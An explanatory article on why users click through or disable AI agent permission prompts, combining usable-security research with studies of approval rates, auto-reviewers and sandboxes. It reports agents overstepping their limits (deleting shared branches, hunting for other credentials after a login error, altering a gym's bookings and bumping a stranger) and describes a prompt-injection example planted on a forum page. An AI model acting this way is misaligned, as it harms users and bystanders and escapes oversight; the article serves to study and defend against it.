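# Why users ignore AI agent safety guidance and what usable security research predicts

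## AI agents, their permissions and the advice given to users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, accounts or websites as well as answer questions. People use agents to repair software, sort email and make bookings. With this access, an agent can also delete the wrong files or send a private document to a stranger, so the companies that make agents build in checks and advise users to read each permission request, grant narrow access and leave the checks on. Government cybersecurity agencies give similar advice. Many users follow little of it, and either approve nearly everything the agent proposes or switch the checks off.

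Users ignored security guidance before AI agents existed. Researchers in usable security, the study of how people use security features, observed this with passwords, browser warnings and phone app permissions, and tested several explanations for it. Whether those explanations apply to agents depends on how an agent works and what its user is supposed to do.

### From request to result

Suppose the owner of a small web shop finds that her discount codes have stopped working. She starts a coding agent in the folder that holds the shop's code and asks it to find and fix the fault. The language model inside the agent can only produce text, so it writes tool requests, such as a request to read a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then writes its next request. A repair may take dozens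 of these rounds. The agent searches for the discount function, changes a line, runs the program's tests, finds that one still fails, changes another line, and reports back when the tests pass.

A permission prompt shows the owner an action the model has requested, and the software runs the action only if she allows it. Products differ in which actions trigger a prompt. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the owner before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, but not before reading files in the project folder. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work, an agent that operates in services such as Gmail, prompts the owner before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything.

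Permission prompts usually offer more than yes and no. ChatGPT lets users deny an action, allow it once, allow low-risk actions from then on or, for some accounts, always allow. Anthropic's browser agent lets users allow one action or always allow actions on the site. Users are therefore often deciding about later actions as well as the current one, at a moment when they want to get on with the job.

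### The settings a user meets

If the shop owner approves each action, she answers a prompt for nearly every edit and test run. She can reduce the number of prompts with an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets a type of action run without one. Allowing only the command that runs the tests adds little risk, but allowing every Python command removes almost all the protection the prompts provide, because a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as it can test a discount code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users set up such blanket rules for convenience.

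A sandbox, by contrast, limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox in Codex, its coding agent. By default, the operating system blocks network access and lets commands write only inside the project folder. The agent can edit and test within these limits without asking, but a prompt appears when it needs to go beyond them, for instance to download a missing package. If a folder has no version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, OpenAI recommends starting with read-only access. The sandbox covers commands run on the computer but not a mailbox that the user has connected to the agent. Codex can ask separately about actions in connected apps.

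The user can also let an automatic reviewer answer the prompts. The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks each action in her place. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless she changes the setting. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has a built-in reviewer. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as a separate system called Sentinel that allows an action, blocks it or passes it to the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic has made "auto mode", which uses such a reviewer, the built-in default for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The software goes back to prompting the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

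The last mode, bypass, lets the agent act without asking. Both coding agents label it as a hazard. Claude Code's switch for it contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and OpenAI marks its own version "not recommended", though it also gives it the short name "yolo". In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action still apply, and deleting the whole home directory still brings up a prompt unless the user has turned that off too. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility. The software records her acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions, so the agent can work unsupervised for months after she has accepted once.

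These defaults change quickly. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the agents relied on frequent prompts at least part of the time. The advice to read every prompt covers fewer actions in a product that uses an automatic reviewer by default.

### Two sources of harm

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns individuals that "an error or manipulation" can trigger actions they never wanted. Errors include overreach, in which an agent goes beyond the task the user gave it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only those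 on his own machine. In another, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began to search the computer for other credentials it might use. Anthropic distinguishes these overeager acts from honest mistakes, in which the agent takes a shared resource for a private test copy, and from a model pursuing a goal of its own. In all of these, the harm starts with the agent rather than an attacker.

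When an AI agent goes beyond what its user approved, it can affect people who never used it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted an assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user got the booking he requested, but he had not explicitly approved the method.

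Manipulation mostly means prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. If the shop owner's agent looks up an error message on a public forum, a page there might contain a line telling AI agents to upload the shop's configuration file to some address. The model receives the owner's request and the forum page as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which part carries authority. George Chalhoub of University College London said in Fortune (2025) that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the model deceived instead of a person.

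Both sources of harm can produce the same command. A request to upload the configuration file looks the same in a permission prompt whether text on a forum page triggered it or the agent chose it as a way to help with the repair. The owner can refuse the upload without knowing its cause, as long as she sees that the file contains the shop's passwords.

### What makers and governments tell users to do

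The most detailed official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is written for organisations with security staff, while individuals have only shorter notices and help pages from the agents' makers. The advice in all these sources amounts to four demands, which differ considerably in how much effort they require of a user and when.

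Reading a prompt takes a little effort every time. OpenAI tells users to check that an action looks correct and that they are comfortable with any information it shares. For ChatGPT's connected apps, it tells them to check the account as well. Anthropic advises Claude Code users who work with untrusted material to review commands before approving them and to verify changes to critical files. This advice assumes that the user can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. A professional programmer often can, but the shop owner may have turned to an agent because she lacks that skill.

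Users who want to narrow an agent's access have to decide how before it starts work. OpenAI suggests letting the browser agent research a holiday while logged out of all accounts. It also suggests giving the agent specific tasks, because a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves room for a hidden instruction to steer it. Axios reports that Muse users can separate permission to read from permission to change things, and can limit a grant to one task, transaction or period. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Anthropic "strongly" advises against using the browser in Cowork, its agent for office work, to manage sensitive information. Taken literally, that advice rules out much of what people want agents for, since a shop's program sits next to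 customer records and payment keys, and an inbox is sensitive almost by definition.

Isolating an agent takes some technical skill to set up but little attention afterwards. Anthropic restricts bypass mode to containers or virtual machines (sealed-off computers simulated in software) without internet access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says agents should always run in a sandbox, according to the technology news site DIGIT. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything inside the agent's container, including the credentials for Codex. If a product turns the sandbox on by default, as Codex does, the user doesn't have to do anything to isolate the agent.

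Watching the agent work is the most open-ended task that safety guidance gives users. Anthropic tells users of its browser agent to stop the task if Claude brings up unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to review, approve and monitor what the agent does, especially where other people's services are involved. OpenAI advises programmers to save the project's state often, look through the changes and roll back what went wrong. This review can wait until the agent has finished, which works for code but can't undo an email already sent. Live supervision also removes part of the reason for delegating, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies concede in their joint guidance that agents can outpace human monitoring.

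Users could not follow some of this advice even if they tried. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. Cowork offered no way to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. These closed products change from month to month, so the faults may be gone. The faults still matter when measuring how often users disregard advice, because a user who approved nothing in agent mode may never have been asked to approve anything.

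### Four things called ignoring

Usable security research studies why protections that work in theory can fail in use, and it looks for causes in the design as well as the user. Researchers watch people do tasks in a laboratory, question them, and analyse records from software in everyday use. Michael and Roesner describe the central problem with permissions as how easily users can set policies that match their security needs. Earlier studies they cite found that people grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them, and that granting permissions automatically leaves them with less insight and control. Agents make the problem harder because a coding agent can propose any command, while a phone app requests permissions from a short fixed list, such as access to the camera or contacts.

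When a user does not do what the guidance recommends, at least four different things may have happened.

The shop owner may never have seen the advice above, because most of it is on help pages and nothing about repairing a discount code leads her there. Claude Code does show each terminal user a one-time notice with a link, the first time it starts in auto mode by default. Rewriting the help pages won't reach people who never open them. They need the advice inside the product when a choice comes up, or a default that is safe even if they haven't read it.

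A user may also see a warning but not understand it. A shop owner who saves a rule allowing all Python commands may believe she has allowed one harmless tool, or she may think the sandbox protects her mailbox. A clearer prompt that explains what the command could do to the shop can help, and so can training, if she has the background to use it.

A user who rejects the advice and turns on bypass mode understands the advice well enough. She has weighed an afternoon of interruptions against a danger she has never experienced. More explanation will not change her mind unless she has misjudged the danger, but making the safe option easier to use might. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring, and presents auto mode as a replacement for bypass mode that does not bring back the interruptions.

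The last kind of user accepts the advice and follows it until her attention lapses. She reads the first ten prompts carefully, finds them all harmless, and by the fortieth is approving before she has taken in the text. The makers call this approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Meta's executives told Axios that they also worried about reflexive approval when they designed Muse. Reminding this user to read carefully only repeats what she already believes. Showing her fewer prompts would help, as would prompting her only for actions that matter.

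The four can look identical from outside. According to OpenAI's documentation, the activity log that organisations can switch on in Codex records whether a tool request was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or a saved setting, but not the reason for it. A quick approval from the shop owner could fit any of the four, so telling them apart takes interviews or experiments as well as counts from the log.

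## What users do when an agent asks for permission

Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August. It doesn't explain how it measured either rate. Some users switched to auto mode between the two reports and stopped answering most prompts, so the rise may partly come from a change in who was still answering.

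Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single actions, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that they examine plans more closely. These rejections show that users don't approve everything they are shown, but the gap is weak evidence about how carefully they read commands. A plan contains many choices that a user may want to change, and objecting is easy before the work starts, while a request to run the tests leaves little to object to.

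### Fewer prompts by choice

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In Anthropic's August data, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That 62% includes both users who once turned off prompts for a single test command and users who have not seen a prompt in months.

Allow-rules are nearly as common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Almost everyone who writes a rule writes a dangerous one in the first case, and about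 half do in the second.

Counts from outside the company are lower. The security firm UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python command and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad permission to execute code in 2.5% of 2,660 public agent setups.

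These numbers conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to, because Anthropic counted people and UpGuard counted files, and one person may have a file for each project. Someone with a blanket rule in one of ten projects would count as one user with such a rule in Anthropic's figures, but only a tenth of their files would have it in UpGuard's. Developers also normally keep these files private, so the ones UpGuard found may be atypical in either direction.

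The software contributes to how broad users' permission rules are. UpGuard describes how Claude Code, after a user repeatedly approves similar actions, offers to save a rule that can allow a command with any arguments. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably prevent users from setting broad rules. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in bypass mode.

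### Approval rates when most requests are harmless

Anthropic roughly concludes from a 97% approval rate that nobody is reading the permission prompts, though it grants that most of them are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, we can learn very little from the rate about the people answering.

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred concerns a dangerous action. A user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99% of prompts, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Real users also refuse some harmless requests, because they have changed their minds or would rather do the step another way. If *b* is the base rate (the share of prompts that concern a dangerous action), *c* the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions the user stops) and *f* the share of harmless requests the user refuses, then

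approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

If 1% of permission prompts are dangerous and users refuse 2% of the harmless ones, a user who catches every danger approves 97.0% of prompts, and one who catches none approves 98.0%. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, that difference shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. More than 3% of prompts would have to be dangerous for the 97% approval rate alone to prove that users approve some dangerous ones.

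The true base rate is probably lower than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that only 0.8% of its models' agent actions appeared irreversible. That figure includes many actions that would never prompt a request for permission, and some irreversible actions are exactly what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues report a closer comparison from OpenAI, a snapshot of internal use in which Codex made 720 requests to act outside its sandbox. An automatic reviewer examined all of them and approved 713. The reviewer may have missed some dangers, but the result shows that a reviewer can check every request and still approve 99%, a higher share than Claude Code's users do.

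Measuring how careful people are therefore requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. The simplest way to know is to plant one.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it caused no harm.

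The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
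| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, which suggests that people and software found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Research on repeated warnings predicts this kind of decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group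 or whether the timing of the command was randomized.

Fatigue could not explain most of the failures, even if it caused the whole decline. Testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the beginning of a session, when they had seen few prompts.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because nothing of their own was at stake and they may reasonably have assumed that no command in a study environment could do much harm. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more attentive, or made them hurry to finish the coding. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger was to someone concentrating on another task.

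Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and a low score for people makes that change look better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that people who must constantly confirm actions stop doing it safely. He pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, but asked for independent confirmation only of the company's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. To follow that advice well, users would have to be far more attentive than the average tester in its study.

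There is some evidence that people also let harmful actions through in real work, where their own systems are at risk. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are far from typical, and an allow-rule may have let some of these actions through without anyone clicking to approve them.

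Independent researchers have also found that people rarely notice when an agent goes wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The experiment tested deception in general, not permission prompts, so it can't confirm the 13.6% figure, but it makes a figure of that size more plausible.

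People do better when reviewing is their only job. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 agent requests, six of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55% of the unsafe ones. They caught the other 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's study, even though the harm in many requests came from earlier steps that the prompt did not show. For example, one request was to send an approved auditor a file that the agent had filled with data the user wanted kept private.

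The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause. The volunteers had no coding to finish, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Someone using an agent at work is busy with something else and may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request. Anthropic's testers were closer to that situation, so their result is the better guide to everyday use, though the 13.6% figure depends too much on the setting to apply everywhere.

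### Watching instead of approving

Approvals are only one way to supervise an agent. In its February study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience and reached a more favourable view of them than its August article suggests.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, users who auto-approve every action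 may be supervising as much as before, only at a different moment, and a count of approvals would not capture it.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so everyone started by approving actions, and those who disliked it gradually stopped. Software is unusually easy to check afterward because a programmer can run it, so the pattern may not hold for an agent that handles email or money. Another explanation is that users who have turned off the prompts can't use them to refuse an action, so interrupting is the main way left to stop it.

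Why people interrupt matters more for safety. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or "excessive". Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic does not list dangerous actions among the common reasons, though "excessive" may cover some overreach.

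Logs from outside the company show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code's turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They objected far more often once the turn was over, after about 46% of prompts, usually to correct the agent or report that something had failed. They did so just as much in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. These developers cared about the result, but an objection at the end of a turn comes after the command has run. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so anyone hoping to stop a deletion midway had to be watching and react quickly.

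*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and allows a more direct test of Anthropic's interpretation. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. If developers compensated for granting more autonomy, they should use more safeguards or review the remaining approval requests more closely. But autonomy had no significant link with any safeguard in the survey, and developers who granted more of it tended to approve actions without close review more often.

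Of all the developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and the difference between them and the other developers was small enough to be due to chance. Developers did show some sense of which requests matter, since the share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

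Experienced users still supervise, but they mostly watch whether the agent is doing the job well. An agent that fixes the shop owner's discount codes and uploads her configuration file along the way gives them little reason to step in. Users may also auto-approve more without trusting the agent more, although Anthropic suggests trust as the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time.

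### Reports of lost and leaked files

None of these figures measures how often poor review leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a record of harm, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and an official vulnerability database. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Among cases where it was possible to tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% were irreversible.

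The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then reviewed its work. They judged that user review played a part in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the software around it in 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its protection against deletion so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

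This doesn't mean that poor review causes a third of all accidents with agents. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection leaves out users who read a prompt and refused a bad command. It also leaves out anyone who lost a file and never posted about it.

In 80 of the 105 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, so there was no request to read. Prompts would have stopped only about 11 of those 80 if users had caught problems at the rate of Anthropic's testers, and 36 at the rate of the volunteers who did nothing but review.

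In 31 cases, six of which also belong to the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install a Python program. The prompt shows the script's name but none of its code, so a user who reads every word still can't tell what she is allowing.

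## When following safety advice costs more than it saves

Reading a prompt that doesn't reveal what a script will do takes time and adds no safety. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used cases like this to argue that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible choice, because following it would burden them more than the harm it prevents.

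Everyone has to spend time following security advice every day, while an attack harms only a few people each year. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes a year per user, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user more than a second a day therefore uses more time in total than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

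In general, a precaution is worth following when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of harm in a year without the precaution, *H* is the loss to the user, *s* is the share of the harm that the precaution prevents, and *C* is the yearly cost of the effort. Herley complains that security experts usually check only whether the left side is above zero.

### Passwords, phishing and certificate errors

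Websites in 2009 told people to choose long passwords with digits and symbols, change them often, never write them down and use a different one for every site. The typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so following the last rule alone meant remembering nearly four times as many passwords. Doing so made her safer only if a criminal stole her password from one site and tried it on another. A strong password doesn't help if she types it into a fake site or if a program on her computer records her keystrokes.

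To estimate the most that users could gain from all password advice together, Herley divided PayPal's yearly fraud losses, which he estimated at $8.8 million, by its 70 million active users. The result was under 13 cents each, or about one minute of work at the minimum wage. This estimate is shaky because he applied PayPal's fraud rate to its revenue. If the rate described the value of all payments, which was much larger, the loss per user would be much larger too. Customers would still have paid little of it themselves, because American rules capped their liability for most unauthorised transfers at $50 if they reported the loss within two days, even if they had kept the PIN with the card.

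The advice on phishing was to read a site's address before typing a password, and it grew each time criminals adapted. Users first had to distrust addresses made of numbers, then misspelled names, then addresses that contained a bank's real name in the wrong place. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Herley also calculates that advice which halves the risk should take no more than 0.36 seconds a day, but that figure assumes the advice removes the whole risk. For advice that removes half, the limit should be 0.18 seconds.

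Browsers show a certificate error when they can't verify a site's identity. Almost all of these errors came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates, and Herley found no evidence that the warning had ever saved anyone from harm. If the chance that a warning prevents harm is practically zero, even a few seconds of effort are too many. But he also notes that phishing sites avoided using certificates so they wouldn't trigger a warning. The warnings may have stopped one type of attack, and if so, the few remaining losses are a poor guide to how many the warnings prevent.

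In *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, Schneier (2009) welcomed Herley's paper, saying it "sounds like me". Communications of the ACM's *Should people follow the security advice we give them?* called the limit of one second a day "a frighteningly low bar". Herley thought much security advice did some good, and he did not tell users to ignore it. But he objected that the people who write it treat users' time as free. He valued one hour from every American adult online at $2.6 billion, based on twice the minimum wage.

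### A limited budget of effort

Herley's condition applies to one precaution at a time, but people have to deal with all of them together. In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The answers depended on the benefits and burdens to the employees personally, including burdens they only expected. The researchers concluded that people comply less after a certain point, and called this limited willingness to spend effort on security the compliance budget. Someone who has used up the budget can follow a new precaution only by neglecting another. In *"Comply or die" is dead* (2013), Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that people broke policies when security seemed to conflict with productive work.

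Prompts about harmless actions use up the same limited attention as prompts about dangerous ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews and then gets worse with each further one. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked all 125 actions in the test set, but only 22% did when the reviewer checked the 72% that looked riskiest. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show that real people do. If they do, asking users to review more actions can make them less safe as well as slower.

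There is far more security advice than anyone could follow. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 1,264 documents and found 374 pieces of advice for ordinary users, including 205 from the American government. The 41 security professionals who rated the advice judged 89% of it effective and, between them, placed 118 pieces among the top five things a user should do. That number is high partly because each professional saw only 38 pieces on average. But ordinary users placed 146 pieces in their top three, and their priorities had little or no relation to the professionals'.

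Some of the advice is impossible to follow in full. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, calculated that remembering a random, unique password for each of 100 accounts takes as much memory as learning 1,361 digits of pi.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why lists of security precautions grow and rarely shrink. Suppose an expert says that a password must have more than six characters to be safe. A break-in would support the claim, but years without one can't refute it, because one could still happen. Even the fifteen years Herley spent using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer without trouble don't refute it. Experts can therefore always find a reason to add precautions, but they can't prove that any are unnecessary.

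Suppose a shop owner has run her agent in bypass mode for a year without losing a file. Her experience doesn't refute the advice against bypass mode, and she can't learn from the advice how much she is risking. Researchers could test the advice by comparing the losses of similar users who do and don't follow it over a set period, such as a year.

### What it costs to read every prompt

Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether reading prompts is worth a given user's time. We can still work out how much harm an agent would have to cause to make it worthwhile, as in the illustrative example below.

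Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, which fits Anthropic's description of "dozens or hundreds" of daily decisions, and spends five seconds on each. Over 220 working days she spends about 31 hours, worth $1,530 at $50 an hour. If she stops 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reading the prompts saves her money only if the agent would otherwise cause her more than about $11,200 of harm a year (the cost of her time divided by her catch rate).

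The result depends heavily on the number of prompts and the catch rate. The table's 45% catch rate comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which the volunteers' only task was reviewing.

| Prompts a day | Seconds on each | Dangerous actions stopped | Yearly cost of reading | Yearly harm at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 13.6% | $1,530 | $11,200 |
| 100 | 5 | 45% | $1,530 | $3,400 |
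| 10 | 5 | 13.6% | $150 | $1,100 |
| 10 | 5 | 45% | $150 | $340 |
| 10 | 30 | 45% | $920 | $2,000 |

Reducing prompts helps only if those removed concern harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argued to the American government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

The agent's access matters even more. On a hobby project with older copies of every file, the developer might lose an afternoon of work, worth $200, in the worst accident. Reading 100 prompts a day would be justified only if 56 such accidents happened a year. If the agent can delete a production database and the loss would cost her $200,000, one accident every 18 years is enough to justify it. With ten prompts a day and a 45% catch rate, one accident in almost 600 years would justify reading them.

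The same advice therefore can't suit both projects. In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley (2016) makes this point about browsers, which show the same warnings to people whose accounts differ in value by orders of magnitude. He says most security advice suits the most valuable accounts.

The example also underestimates the cost of reading prompts, because it counts the five seconds of reading but not the interruption. If prompts take up 5% of the developer's eight-hour day, the yearly cost rises to $4,400 and the harm needed to justify it rises to about $32,000.

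Her reading adds less when other protections are in place. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only six of the 1,053 commands that the automatic reviewer would have let through. If that reviewer already checks every command, reading 100 prompts a day would be worth her time only if the harm at stake, including harm the reviewer would prevent, exceeded roughly $270,000 a year. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, but that amount is far more than most individual users have at risk.

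### Losses too large to average

In a calculation of this type, a 1% chance of losing $200,000 counts as a loss of $2,000. That is reasonable for a bank, which has enough customers for losses to average out. The shop owner has only one shop, and losing its customer records could close it, so she might sensibly pay much more than $2,000 a year to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

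Agents also cause losses that nobody can refund. More than half of the irreversible accidents Zhong and colleagues collected ended in total loss of the data, such as personal files without a backup. In 42% of all cases, the harm reached beyond the agent's project, so users who think only of the project underestimate what they could lose.

Rare, ruinous losses are a good reason not to rely on averages, but reading prompts does little to prevent them. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would reduce the shop owner's chance of ruin from 1% to 0.86%. With a backup that the agent can't reach, she could recover from the same deletion in an afternoon, and the backup would protect her even on days when she is tired. A backup can't undo a leak, so for passwords and customer data she has to limit what the agent can read or send.

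### Harm to employers and strangers

In economics, an externality is a burden that people place on others without compensating them. Herley mainly considered the effort that crime and security advice impose on users. People who use agents can also place such burdens on others.

Suppose an agent's unreviewed actions would cost a company $20,000 a year, and the employee running the agent would bear 5% of that loss through extra work and lost standing. If she reads 100 prompts a day and catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, she prevents about $2,700 of harm using $1,530 of working time, so the company gains. Only $136 of the prevented harm would have fallen on her, and although the company pays for her time, the reading makes her miss her deadline. If employees weigh the personal burden of complying against the personal benefit, as Beautement and colleagues found, she will probably approve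 the prompts without reading them.

Her employer can change that by giving her time for the review or by choosing the agent's settings. Strangers usually can't, and the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list to someone else's assistant had no say in how that assistant was set up. Herley's condition may be right that the user won't check such actions, but it doesn't justify not checking, because it leaves out the customer's loss. When we judge whether users *should* follow a piece of advice, we have to include harm to everyone in *H*, which makes some advice that users sensibly ignore worth following.

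### Whether people calculate

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people weigh the costs and benefits of security at all. They gave participants simulated bank accounts holding up to $5 of real money and told them the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which required a code from their phone at every login and blocked either 50% or 90% of attacks. The researchers put a dollar value on participants' time to calculate which choice was worth more.

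In the first round, which 125 people completed, 48% made the better choice. In the second, 58% did. Choosing at random between the two options would be right about half the time, so the first result is weak evidence that people were calculating. In that round, 63% chose well at high risk, compared with 33% at the lowest risk. Using the code was never worth the time at the lowest risk, so most of those participants took too much protection, whereas Herley's argument would lead us to expect them to take too little.

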